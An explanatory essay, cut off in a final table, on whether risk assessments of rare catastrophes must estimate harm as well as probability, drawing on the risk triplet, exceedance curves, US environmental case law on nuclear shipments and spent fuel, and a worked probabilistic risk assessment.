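# Must a risk assessment quantify the consequences of rare catastrophes, or only their probability?

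## What does a risk assessment measure, and what does a probability alone leave out?

A risk assessment examines what harm an activity could do and how likely that harm is. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical works and space rockets write them, often because regulators require them. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have begun to publish assessments of their models' catastrophic risks. Some assessments of rare disasters give only a probability, or a word such as "low" in its place. People disagree about whether such an assessment covers the whole risk or only part of it.

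Two hypothetical chemical plants each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a major release of toxic gas. A release would kill 10 people at the smaller plant and 100,000 at the larger one. A probability-only report, which gives the likelihood of a harmful event but doesn't estimate the harm it would do, would be the same for both. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an average of 0.0001 deaths a year at the smaller plant and 1 death a year at the larger. These are averages over a very long run, since in almost every year nobody would die at either plant.

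Suppose a regulator can pay for a safety system at only one of the two plants, and the system would halve the chance of a release there. It would save an average of 0.00005 lives a year at the smaller plant and 0.5 at the larger one. The regulator would have no reason to prefer either plant if the risk assessments gave only the probability of a release.

### The risk triplet and the exceedance curve

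Engineers have a standard way of writing down what is missing. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still defines risk by these questions, as the glossary entry NRC's *Probabilistic risk analysis* shows. Each set of answers makes a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence, the amount of harm it would do. The risk is the whole set:

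R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick call the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), scenarios and consequences without probabilities, a *hazard*, meaning a source of danger. They have no name for the pairs (sᵢ, pᵢ), which a probability-only report contains.

The table shows what one can do with all three columns. The figures are invented, harm is measured in deaths, and at most one of the four events happens in a year.

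| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak inside the works | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01111 | 0.01 |
| Fire in a storage hall | 0.001 | 10 | 0.00111 | 0.01 |
| Tank rupture, wind away from the town | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.00011 | 0.02 |
| Tank rupture, wind towards the town | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |

The rows run from the mildest outcome to the worst, and the fourth column adds each scenario's probability to those of all the worse ones. Only the last scenario kills 5,000, so the chance of at least 5,000 deaths is 0.00001. Two scenarios kill 200 or more, so the chance of at least 200 deaths is 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011. Plotting this column on the vertical axis and deaths on the horizontal axis produces a staircase that descends to the right. This is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability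 of at least a given amount of harm.

Kaplan and Garrick call it the risk curve and recommend smoothing the steps, because each row stands for a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. Their best-known examples come from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government study of accidents at commercial nuclear plants, which also plotted the frequency of deaths from air crashes and dam failures. On logarithmic axes, such a curve runs between two limits, the probability of any damage and the largest damage possible, and a report that gives only a probability provides at best the first.

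The *expected loss* is the sum of the table's last column, 0.09 deaths a year. US nuclear regulators call this "probability-weighted consequences", and it is also the area under the staircase. More than half of it comes from the rarest row, so an analyst who dropped that row because 1 in 100,000 looked negligible would cut the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.04.

The *conditional expected loss* is the average harm given that an event has happened, or given that harm has passed some threshold. Here, the average given at least one death is 0.09 / 0.01111, or about 8 deaths. The average given at least 50 deaths includes only the two ruptures, and is (0.02 + 0.05) / 0.00011, or about 636. An event's expected loss is its probability times its conditional expected loss, so a report that gives only the probability omits the second factor. For the two plants at the start, that factor is 10 and 100,000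 respectively.

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than "probability times consequence", and for them none of these numbers is the risk itself. Even one curve is too little, they argue, because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies. They would draw a family of curves, which could show, for instance, that the analyst is 90% confident that harm of a given size or worse occurs no more often than a stated frequency. When the consequence is uncertain too, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) recommends a probability curve over its possible sizes. On this view, an analyst who doesn't know the exact death toll should still fill in the consequence column.

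The scheme has a weak spot in its consequence column, though. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row called "other" for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating how often they occur from the fact that none has occurred yet. This gives a frequency but not a number of deaths, and it is hard to see how it could give one, since nobody knows what the scenarios are.

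### What people mean by "risk"

If everyone used "risk" as Kaplan and Garrick do, an assessment that left out consequences would not be a risk assessment. Safety standards come close to that usage. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It defines risk analysis as identifying hazards and estimating the risk, so an analyst who follows the guide has to estimate severity as well as probability. The guide also asks for a judgement of what is tolerable on both components.

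Many competent people use "risk" to mean only probability. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, reports that risk can mean either the probability that a system fails in a given period or the probabilities and consequences of the failure scenarios, summarized as the chances that losses exceed different levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), probability is the oldest quantitative sense of the word, and "risk" as an expected value entered risk analysis only with the Reactor Safety Study.

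Giving only the probability does little harm when everyone already knows the loss. One of Paté-Cornell's examples is the loss of a space mission through a failed heat shield. Either shield's failure would destroy the mission, so an engineer choosing between two shields for the same craft can compare them by failure probability alone. Probability alone is not enough to compare the chemical plants, because the loss at one is 10,000 times the loss at the other.

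Attempts to agree on a single definition of risk have not gone well. Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, set up a committee to define the term. Kaplan recalls that the committee gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), written by a later committee, lists the triplet as one of several risk metrics, along with expected consequences. It adds that no metric is risk itself and that the right choice depends on the situation. It includes consequences in what a risk description usually contains, but allows the description to be "qualitative and/or quantitative". The glossary therefore supports including severity in a risk assessment, but perhaps not a requirement to quantify it.

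### Naming, describing and quantifying

A risk assessor can be more or less specific about a consequence. They can *name* the harm by saying that a release could kill people outside the fence. They can *describe* it by saying that the gas would reach a residential district and the harm would be severe. Or they can *quantify* it by estimating between 2,000 and 20,000 deaths. A range, an upper bound or a probability distribution counts as quantifying, but an adjective like "severe" does not, because it fits 10 deaths as well as 100,000.

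In a half-hour explanation of the triplet, Kaplan, one of its inventors, gave an example that quantifies only some of the consequences. The scenario is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%. The consequences he lists are $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems, and embarrassment and loss of reputation.

Official definitions differ on whether a description of risk must include the amount of harm. The US Department of Energy accepts a quantitative or qualitative expression of risk, provided that it accounts for both the probability and the amount of harm. In the glossary of the National Academies Press' *Understanding Risk*, descriptions of risk usually include what may be harmed, the hazard that may harm it, and a judgement of likelihood. A probability-only report that names the harm would fit that description, although the same glossary includes understanding seriousness among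 the aims of risk analysis.

Paté-Cornell objects that nobody can use adjectives to compare risks consistently, as a regulator with one safety system and two plants must do. She also wants the computation to include extremes even when their probabilities look small, and thinks that anyone who ignores a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk management standards allow qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures, and that figures used badly compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. That is a good reason to report a wide range, but it seems a weaker reason to report no figure at all, since readers will then supply their own, probably without noticing.

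A *threshold probability* is the probability that harm exceeds a stated size. For the plant in the table, the probability of more than 50 deaths in a year is 0.00011. Both sides can claim this figure as the kind they want, since it is a probability but also specifies a number of deaths. Often the threshold appears only in a definition. If a report defines a "major release" as one that kills more than 50 people, the probability of a major release is a threshold probability.

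A threshold probability does carry some information about harm. If there is a 0.00011 chance of more than 50 deaths, the expected loss must be at least 50 × 0.00011 = 0.0055 deaths a year. The actual expected loss in the table is 0.09, about sixteen times that minimum. Changing the last row from 5,000 deaths to 50,000 leaves the threshold probability at 0.00011 but raises the expected loss to 0.54 deaths a year, and the conditional expected loss above the threshold from about 636 deaths to about 4,700. The gap between the minimum and the actual expected loss can be far wider where very large losses are common enough to dominate the average.

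The choice of threshold also matters, because a threshold of 5 deaths leaves the two plants from the opening indistinguishable, but only the larger plant can cross a threshold of 50. Each threshold probability is one point on the exceedance curve, and several together give a rough idea of its shape. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel in which every cell is a threshold probability. The chance that at least one person receives a radiation dose of 1 mr or more is about 12 in a million. The chance that at least 1,000 people each receive 1,000 mr or more is about 2.6 in a million. The whole table shows how slowly the probability falls as the harm grows, which no single cell can show.

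### Where a duty to quantify can come from

The most general reason a risk assessment must include something is that the decision-maker needs it. Kaplan and Garrick hold that risk analysis always serves a decision, in which risk is weighed alongside costs and benefits. What the assessment must include therefore depends on the decision. An engineer comparing two valves for the same tank may need only failure probabilities. A town deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready needs an estimate of the disaster's size, and so does anyone weighing a plant's benefits against its dangers. If the harm is so bad that the decision would be the same at any plausible size, there is no need to estimate the size, but someone has to have examined the plausible sizes to know that.

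A company can also bind itself by publishing a promise to assess the catastrophic risks of its products. What it must then do depends on what it means by risk, and for AI the definition is still unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with the ISO/IEC safety guide, which defines it as a combination of probability and severity. They prefer the safety guide for frontier AI because the main aim is to protect human life. A company that made its promise under the guide's definition would have to estimate severity, though not necessarily in deaths or dollars.

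The US rule for commercial space launches, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public on the ground is no more than 0.0001 and the probability of casualty for any one member of that public is no more than 1 in a million. Operators must also guard against rare disasters outside the areas they control. They can do this with a system for aborting the flight, by demonstrating reliability to the regulator's satisfaction, or by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 *conditional* expected casualties, meaning the number expected if that failure occurs. *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, counts multiple casualties, massive toxic exposures and extensive property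 or environmental damage among these disasters.

A regulator might want the conditional figure because high reliability can keep the collective figure low even when a failure would do considerable harm. For example, a rocket that fails once in 1,000 flights could meet the collective limit of 0.0001 even if each failure caused 0.1 casualties on average, a hundred times the conditional limit.

The same rule uses a probability alone where the outcome is already fixed. For aircraft, the probability of a collision with debris capable of causing a casualty must not exceed 1 in a million. Where an operator relies on a flight hazard analysis, eCFR § 450.109 requires an assessment of each hazard's "likelihood and severity" but doesn't name a unit for severity. The drafters evidently knew how to require a number of casualties when they wanted one, so it is harder to read that requirement into "likelihood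 and severity."

Statutes are often even less specific. A legislature may order an agency to consider a project's effects or risks without specifying whether the agency must quantify a disaster that will probably never happen. In the United States, that question has gone to court.

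## Does US environmental law require agencies to analyse consequences as well as probabilities?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. If an action would "significantly" affect the environment, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, a long public document on the effects and the alternatives. An agency that isn't sure can first write a shorter environmental assessment, and if that ends in a "finding of no significant impact", it doesn't have to write the full statement. NEPA governs only the procedure, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may still approve an action that causes it. Opponents who think the study was poor can sue, and judges decide whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences or acted arbitrarily.

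Rare disasters are hard to fit into this scheme. A new highway is certain to destroy some parkland, and an agency can describe the loss. A rule about nuclear shipments may lead to almost no harm for centuries, and then to a single accident that kills a great many people. Congress didn't specify whether such a rule counts as "significant", so agencies and courts have had to decide, mostly in disputes over radioactive material.

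### Nuclear waste on the roads of New York

In 1976 New York City banned trucks from carrying large quantities of radioactive material through the city. Every road off Long Island runs through the city, so Brookhaven National Laboratories, which operated a reactor on the island, sent its spent fuel to Connecticut by barge. In 1981 the US Department of Transportation issued a national rule that routed such trucks onto interstate highways and overrode local bans. After an environmental assessment, the department made a finding of no significant impact, and the city sued.

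The assessment estimated that radiation from accident-free shipments across the country would cause about 3 latent cancer deaths a year, meaning deaths more than a year after exposure. Accidents would add an average of 0.017 a year. The department also estimated that the chance of an accident killing at least one person within about a year of exposure was 0.0009 a year, or roughly once in a thousand years.

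The department relied on two studies for the worst case. The NRC had put the probability of such an accident, anywhere in the country, at 3 in a billion a year. Sandia National Laboratories had estimated the consequences of the worst credible accidents in New York City. A plutonium accident could cause 5 early deaths and 1,800 latent cancer deaths, and a polonium accident could do up to $9 billion in damage, mainly by reducing the value of the land. Multiplying the NRC's probability by Sandia's consequences gives about 5 deaths in a million years, or an average loss of $27 a year. The department concluded that the overall risk was low even with extraordinarily high consequences.

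With this report, the department had estimates of both probability and consequence. The parties disagreed about how good those estimates were and what conclusions they supported.

In *City of New York v. United States Dept. of Transp* (1982), Judge Abraham Sofaer, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York, ruled for the city. He held that an agency facing an unlikely but credible catastrophe must examine its probability, its potential consequences, and the risk the two represent together. He found the Department of Transportation's analysis deficient on all three.

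On probability, he accepted that severe accidents were very unlikely but objected to the department's confidence in its figures. The department had used projections of 641 and 1,911 large shipments a year by 1985, while Sandia's researchers thought the number for New York City too uncertain to estimate. It had checked its results against accident reports that it admitted elsewhere were unreliable. It had also ignored how human error could combine with a crash. If a worker fails to secure a cask properly, a moderate crash might release as much material as a sound cask would release only in the very worst crash, and moderate crashes are far more common.

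Sofaer considered sabotage the most serious gap. Sandia's researchers called its probability unquantifiable, whereas the NRC's study called a massive rupture of a spent-fuel container "essentially impossible". Sofaer wrote that the department had to state its view of the probability, even if that view was only that nobody could reasonably estimate it.

The department had not explained how it interpreted the large differences between its two main sources on consequences. The table gives the figures Sofaer compared for the most severe class of accident in a densely populated area.

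| Cargo | NRC study (1977) | Sandia study (1980) |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | $400 million | 1 latent cancer death; $2 billion |
| Polonium | 117 latent cancer deaths; $300 million | 10 latent cancer deaths; $9 billion |
| Plutonium | 147 latent cancer deaths; $800 million | 1,800 latent cancer deaths; $2 billion |

Sandia's estimate for polonium had fewer than a tenth of the cancer deaths but thirty times the cost. Leonard Solon, the city's own radiation expert, had scaled up a third study, on sabotage, to New York's population density and estimated between 200,000 and 1.3 million latent cancer deaths. The researchers who did that study attacked his method, and Sofaer thought many of their points were valid. He still concluded that the upper limit of the catastrophe was very uncertain and that the department had to deal with that uncertainty.

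Sofaer's last criticism concerned "overall risk", the department's term for roughly expected loss. A few grave accidents almost disappear in a total that also includes many minor ones. Sofaer preferred the Sandia report's "mini-max" analysis, which examines the worst consequences separately from their probability, because consequences can be severe enough to be intolerable even if they are extremely unlikely. He wanted the department to ask whether a credible risk of catastrophe might be significant in itself. The department had evidently taken that risk seriously for some purposes, since it had ordered trucks onto ring roads to reduce the "small, but important" chance of an urban disaster, even though this meant higher radiation doses on normal trips.

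### The appeal

In *City of New York v. United States Department of Transportation* (1983), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed Sofaer by two votes to one. The majority shared his starting point. They wrote that when an action is significant only because it might cause an accident, the agency must do a risk assessment and estimate "both the consequences that might occur and the probability of their occurrence".

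They thought the department had done that well enough. The forecasts of shipments would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to change the probability much, and the highest forecast was only slightly more than 25% above the one the department used. Its consequence figures came from the high end of the available estimates. Because the evidence on sabotage conflicted, the department could reasonably treat sabotage as too remote to discuss further. The agency could choose between overall risk and mini-max analysis, provided that current science could justify its method.

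Judge James Oakes dissented. He thought it "almost nonsense" to deny a significant impact when 1,800 cancer deaths or $9 billion of damage were possible. He wrote that worst cases "have a way of occurring" and listed the Titanic, the Tacoma bridge and several other disasters. He also distrusted the probabilities. The NRC's study had tabulated the risk of nuclear transport alongside the risks of car crashes, lightning and falls. Oakes called such tables absurd because they compared familiar accidents with an activity that had very little history.

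The majority replied that planes do crash and the Titanic did sink, but almost any federal action that involves people or machines *could* cause a serious accident. If the bare possibility were enough, agencies would have to write impact statements for nearly everything. That seems right as an answer to Oakes's point about worst cases, but it does little to address his doubts about the numbers. He quoted two probabilities for an accident in the most severe class, 3 in a billion a year and 1.1 in 100,000, both of which appear in the department's material. They may not describe exactly the same event, but the second is more than 3,000 times the first. At the higher figure, an accident with Sandia's plutonium death toll would account for an average of about 0.02 deaths a year, more than the department's estimate for all transport accidents combined.

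Both Sofaer and the appeals judges would have required the department to consider consequences. They disagreed about whether an agency that has estimated probability and consequences may multiply them and end its analysis if the result is tiny. The Second Circuit allowed this, and its decision has helped agencies ever since.

### The worst-case rule and its replacement

Agencies also had to follow regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that NEPA created. *The Rise and Fall of Worst Case Analysis* describes a rule the council wrote in 1978 for cases in which important information was missing. The agency had to obtain the information unless the cost was exorbitant or the means of getting it were beyond the state of the art. If it couldn't obtain the information, it had to analyse the worst case and indicate how probable that was, so uncertainty about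 consequences meant it had to write more about them.

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) rescinded the worst-case requirement after a long public argument. Under the new rule, an agency that lacked information it needed had to disclose the gap, explain why the missing information was relevant, summarize the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts by methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies should still evaluate impacts with a low probability but catastrophic consequences, provided the analysis is supported by credible scientific evidence, isn't "based on pure conjecture", and falls within the "rule of reason", the courts' principle that an agency need only study what is reasonable.

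The wording of this requirement sets no minimum probability and instead concerns the evidence behind the analysis. Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, describes it slightly differently, as a probability threshold under which agencies discuss only those effects that credible evidence shows to be reasonably foreseeable. Under the actual wording, a one-in-a-million dam failure that engineers understand well would qualify, whereas a likelier harm might not if all the evidence for it were guesswork. The difference could matter a lot for new technologies, because a harm may be poorly understood without being improbable.

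*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. An appeals court had required a worst-case analysis of the resort's effects on mule deer. The Supreme Court held that NEPA itself had never required worst-case analysis, and that the Council on Environmental Quality was entitled to replace its rule requiring one. After the ruling, agencies had to consider low-probability catastrophes but did not have to analyse the worst possible one.

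In February 2025 the council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the 1986 rule on rare catastrophes, effective that April. Agencies now work from their own procedures, court decisions and NEPA's text, which requires analysis of the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of an action and doesn't mention catastrophes. *Methow Valley* still stands because it interprets the statute, so the worst-case requirement has not come back. The NRC already had its own environmental regulations, and the most important ruling on probability-only reports concerns the NRC and doesn't depend on the council's rule.

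### When an agency says it cannot quantify the risk

Before that ruling, two appeals courts had to decide what an agency must do about a risk it claims it can't quantify. Both cases involved deliberate attacks on nuclear plants, whereas Sofaer had dealt with sabotage of road shipments.

In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a case about a nuclear plant near Philadelphia, the Third Circuit ruled that the NRC could not use a general policy statement to avoid considering design changes that might make ordinary severe accidents less harmful without a proper finding that the risks were "remote and speculative". But the court sided with the NRC on sabotage. The agency had argued that it could not measure the risk, and the plant's opponents hadn't offered a meaningful way to analyse it.

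In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider the consequences of a terrorist attack even without a precise probability. The NRC had approved a storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and refused to consider an attack on it, partly because nobody could quantify the probability. The judges pointed out that the NRC was spending considerable effort on protecting plants from terrorists, so it evidently didn't regard the risk as insignificant. Three years later the Third Circuit disagreed, holding that a terrorist attack is too loosely connected to the licensing of a plant for the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to cover it.

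The two rulings on unquantifiable risk are easier to reconcile than they look. An agency may be unable to estimate how likely an attack is but still able to estimate what a successful one would do. Sandia's researchers did this in 1980 by assuming that saboteurs had succeeded and examining the results. If only the probability is unknown, that is a poor reason to omit the consequences as well.

### Fires in spent-fuel pools

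The clearest ruling against a probability-only report is *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups had challenged the commission's findings on spent nuclear fuel. Fuel rods come out of a reactor hot, and radioactive enough to kill someone beside them within minutes. Operators cool them in deep pools of water, where most of the fuel stays because the United States has no permanent repository. Rods exposed to the air can catch fire.

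In 2010 the NRC concluded that spent fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 60 years after the plant's licence ended, up from its earlier figure of 30. In its environmental assessment, it found no significant impact. It analysed the probability of a spent-fuel pool fire in some detail and found it very low, but did not examine the consequences of one.

The challengers cited *Limerick* and argued that the NRC needed a full impact statement unless the risk of fire was "remote and speculative". The NRC cited *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States*, a 1975 decision on reactor accidents, and argued that a very low risk excused it from examining the consequences. The judges rejected both arguments and held that an agency doing an environmental assessment must generally examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences if it happens. The agency may leave out the consequences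 only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero.

A probability above zero does not automatically require a full impact statement, however. The agency may weigh the consequences by their likelihood and find the expected harm insignificant, and the court would defer to that judgement. The NRC could therefore have won with the same low probability if it had also estimated the harm. The court cancelled the NRC's decision and sent the matter back, instructing the agency to account for the consequences of each risk unless its probability was effectively zero.

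The NRC claimed to have found the probability so low that the consequences "could not possibly overcome" it, which is a claim about consequences as well as probability. Two accidents with the same probability can have very different expected losses, as at the two chemical plants, so nobody can rule out a significant expected loss without some idea of the largest plausible death toll. The NRC might have met the court's demand with a bounding analysis, which uses an estimate chosen to be at least as bad as the true value. It told the court that its studies had in effect looked at the most dangerous combinations of conditions at the nuclear plants, but it seems to have used those studies only to bound the probability of a fire.

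The judges gave no number for "effectively zero", and earlier cases don't supply one. In *Carolina* the court said only that some probabilities are so low as to make an event "almost totally unworthy of consideration". The Transportation Department's figure of 3 in a billion a year doesn't set a threshold, because the department had estimated the consequences anyway. The phrase "remote and speculative" covers both low probability ("remote") and lack of evidence ("speculative"). The court's interpretation favours the first meaning, so an agency that knows little about how likely a disaster is would have trouble arguing that its probability is effectively zero.

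The court applied the same reasoning to the missing repository. The NRC had expressed "reasonable assurance" that one would be available when necessary. The judges held that this fell far short of finding the risk of failure remote and speculative, so the NRC had to consider what would happen if nobody ever built one. On leaks from the pools, the NRC had pointed out that past leaks had done little harm to health and that its inspectors would watch for new ones. The judges answered that past leaks might have been harmless because of luck or local conditions, and that the NRC had promised supervision without analysing what would happen over thirty extra years.

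It is less clear that the court wanted numbers. The judges mostly wrote that the NRC must "examine" or "account for" consequences, but they began by faulting it because it "did not calculate" the effects of having no repository. The NRC's second attempt gave the court a chance to be more specific.

### What counts as enough analysis

This time the NRC wrote a full impact statement covering all plants, and it won in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Environmental organizations argued that the NRC had still not quantified the probability that the country would fail to build a repository. The court applied the NRC's own regulation, which requires it to quantify factors "to the fullest extent practicable" and to discuss in words any important factor it can't quantify. The court found it sufficient that the NRC had described the likelihood of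 failure in words and considered the effects of failure across many kinds of environmental harm, especially as the organizations hadn't explained how the NRC could have done better.

In this ruling, the court excused the lack of a figure for probability. A report on a rare catastrophe is more likely to give a probability but no figure for the harm. The regulation treats both gaps alike, so an agency would still have to describe the harm, but could presumably do so in words if it showed why the harm can't readily be calculated.

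Another part of the decision shows that a very brief description of consequences and probability can be enough. The NRC had assumed that somebody would go on guarding and maintaining the stored fuel forever. It described the effects of a failure of that control only as "catastrophic" and the probability only as "remote". The judges accepted the assumption as reasonable, partly because it made the rest of the analysis possible.

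The states had also wanted conservative, bounding estimates. They argued that the NRC had based its pool-fire figures on two plants, with 300 and 860 people per square mile around them, and so had left out the most crowded sites. The NRC conceded that its values weren't worst cases and that an accident could do more harm where more people lived. It defended the values by arguing that the average risk to an *individual* doesn't depend on population density. That may well be true, but the number of deaths does depend on it. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the analysis wasn't strictly bounding but still found it "thorough and comprehensive". It added that it didn't have to follow *Limerick*, the decision the states relied on.

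### A margin of 120

The Supreme Court told judges to be even more deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might bring. The justices reversed. They held that agencies must make many choices about the depth and breadth of an impact statement, and that judges should not "micromanage" those choices if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

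A case about severe nuclear accidents then tested this standard. The NRC licenses US nuclear plants for up to 40 years and can renew their licences for up to 20 years at a time. For renewals, it relies on a generic impact statement that settles many questions for all plants at once. In its 2024 revision of that statement, the NRC rated the environmental impact of severe accidents, those that substantially damage the reactor core, as "small". It accepted that such accidents could have significant consequences but concluded that their probability-weighted consequences were low because the accidents were extremely unlikely.

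Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had neglected the ageing of reactor parts and the effect of climate change on storms and floods. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them on 21 July 2026 in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC had to study the harm from an accident, and the judges treated ageing and climate change as inputs because they can make an accident more likely but are not themselves that harm. The NRC had assessed both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident in an appendix of more than 100 pages.

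The NRC's decision relied heavily on a wide margin for error. The NRC started with a deliberately high estimate, from 1996, of the probability-weighted consequences of severe accidents. Even on that estimate, the consequences were rated "small". The NRC then drew on plant-specific analyses made since 1996, and included hazards such as earthquakes that the original study hadn't quantified. The new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the old ones. (The NRC called this a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", which is impossible; a fall by a factor of 120 is a decrease of about 99%.) Other factors raised the risk by a factor of four or five. Even if the new estimates include none of that increase, a margin of at least a factor of 24 would remain.

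The groups needed to show that ageing or climate change could plausibly use up such a margin, and they offered no estimate that came close, so the decision is hard to fault on its own terms. However, the margin is an average across plants, so some plants may have much smaller margins than others, and both of the figures it compares ultimately come from the industry and its regulator. The judges noted that residents near an unusual plant can ask the NRC to waive the generic finding for that plant. "Small" also describes the product of probability and harm, and the court did not have to decide whether that product fairly summarises a catastrophe.

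### What is left of the duty

The groups had tried to rely on the 2012 spent-fuel ruling, particularly the court's refusal to accept the NRC's inspections as an answer to the danger of leaks. In 2026 the judges distinguished that case, explaining that the NRC had then used oversight as a substitute for analysing the harm, whereas it now used oversight to support an analysis it had done. They didn't question the earlier holding, and they didn't need to apply its rule about pool fires because the NRC had examined the consequences this time.

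A future agency would seem to have a weak case if it argued that, after *Seven County*, judges should defer to its decision to leave out consequences as a choice about depth and breadth. Even under the deferential standard, as the D.C. Circuit described it, a court asks whether the agency "addressed environmental consequences". An agency that stopped at the probability would not have done so, unless it could show that the probability was effectively zero. The more realistic danger for opponents is a thin discussion of consequences, such as a single word or a figure from a convenient site, which a court is now likely to accept.

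The law is much less strict about requiring numbers. The NRC's regulation requires them where practicable, and no court in these cases has made a numerical death toll a general requirement for a valid assessment. But numbers have helped agencies in court. The Transportation Department in 1983 and the NRC in 2026 both won largely because they could show how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. The NRC had no such calculation for pool fires in 2012. To make one, an agency needs a way to estimate how an accident that has never happened would affect people living nearby.

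## How do engineers calculate the consequences of a rare accident?

Engineers can't measure an accident that has never happened, so they break it into more familiar steps. Few reactor cores have melted, but power companies know how often storms cut a plant's electricity supply and how often emergency generators fail to start. Nuclear engineers estimate each step and combine the results, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

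NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, a public introduction to the method, divides the work into three levels. At Level 1, engineers estimate how often accidents would damage the reactor core. At Level 2, they estimate how much radioactive material would escape, and how soon. At Level 3, they model how that material would spread through the surrounding area and estimate the resulting deaths, illnesses and costs. An assessment that stops at Level 1 or Level 2 contains no estimate of harm to people.

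Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of this type of reactor, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. Regulators imagined certain accidents, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and calculated an upper bound on the harm, but they didn't calculate how likely the accidents were. The 1975 study estimated both probabilities and consequences. Engineers kept its method, even though a review panel told the NRC in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary a few months later.

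### One accident from beginning to end

The figures in this example are invented, although several are close to those in real assessments.

A storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid about once in 100 years. The reactor shuts down at once, but its fuel still produces heat and will melt unless pumps keep water flowing over it. Two diesel generators can power the pumps. An engineer draws an *event tree*, which starts with the storm and branches wherever something can work or fail. The first branch is whether the generators start, and the next is whether a backup pump runs.

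The engineer finds the probability at each branch by drawing a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to the smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose each of two generators fails to start 2% of the time. If they failed independently, both would fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. But a batch of bad fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who made the same mistake on each. If such shared causes disable both generators 0.16% of the time, the total is 0.2%, and four-fifths of it comes from the shared causes.

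The backup pump runs on steam and needs only batteries to control it. In one case out of ten it fails, or the batteries run out before anyone restores the power. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is then:

0.01 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year

That is 2,000 times in a billion years of operation. In a real Level 1 assessment, engineers add up the frequencies of many sequences, including ones that begin with fires, earthquakes and burst pipes. The total is the plant's *core-damage frequency*.

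At Level 2, engineers simulate how heat and pressure build up inside the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor. Suppose the containment stays intact in 29% of these accidents, fails after a day or more in 70%, and fails within hours in 1%.

At Level 3, an analyst combines each release with weather records, a population map and the local evacuation plan. A computer model simulates how the radioactive plume spreads downwind and how part of it settles on the ground, especially where it rains. It then calculates how much radiation people receive from the air and the soil, allowing for those who have left. The weather on the day of an accident can't be known in advance, so the analyst repeats the calculation for many samples of weather. This example uses only two, with the wind blowing towards farmland 80% of the time and towards a city 20% of the time.

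The analyst adds up everyone's doses. If 100,000 people each receive 1 rem, roughly what Americans get from natural sources in three years, the collective dose is 100,000 person-rem. If every 2,000 person-rem causes one fatal cancer, the release would kill 50 people over the following decades, though nobody could identify the people it had killed.

| Containment | Wind | Times per billion years | Cancer deaths | Cost |
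|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays intact | Either | 580 | 2 | $30 million |
| Fails late | Towards farmland | 1,120 | 50 | $500 million |
| Fails late | Towards the city | 280 | 250 | $3 billion |
| Fails early | Towards farmland | 16 | 200 | $10 billion |
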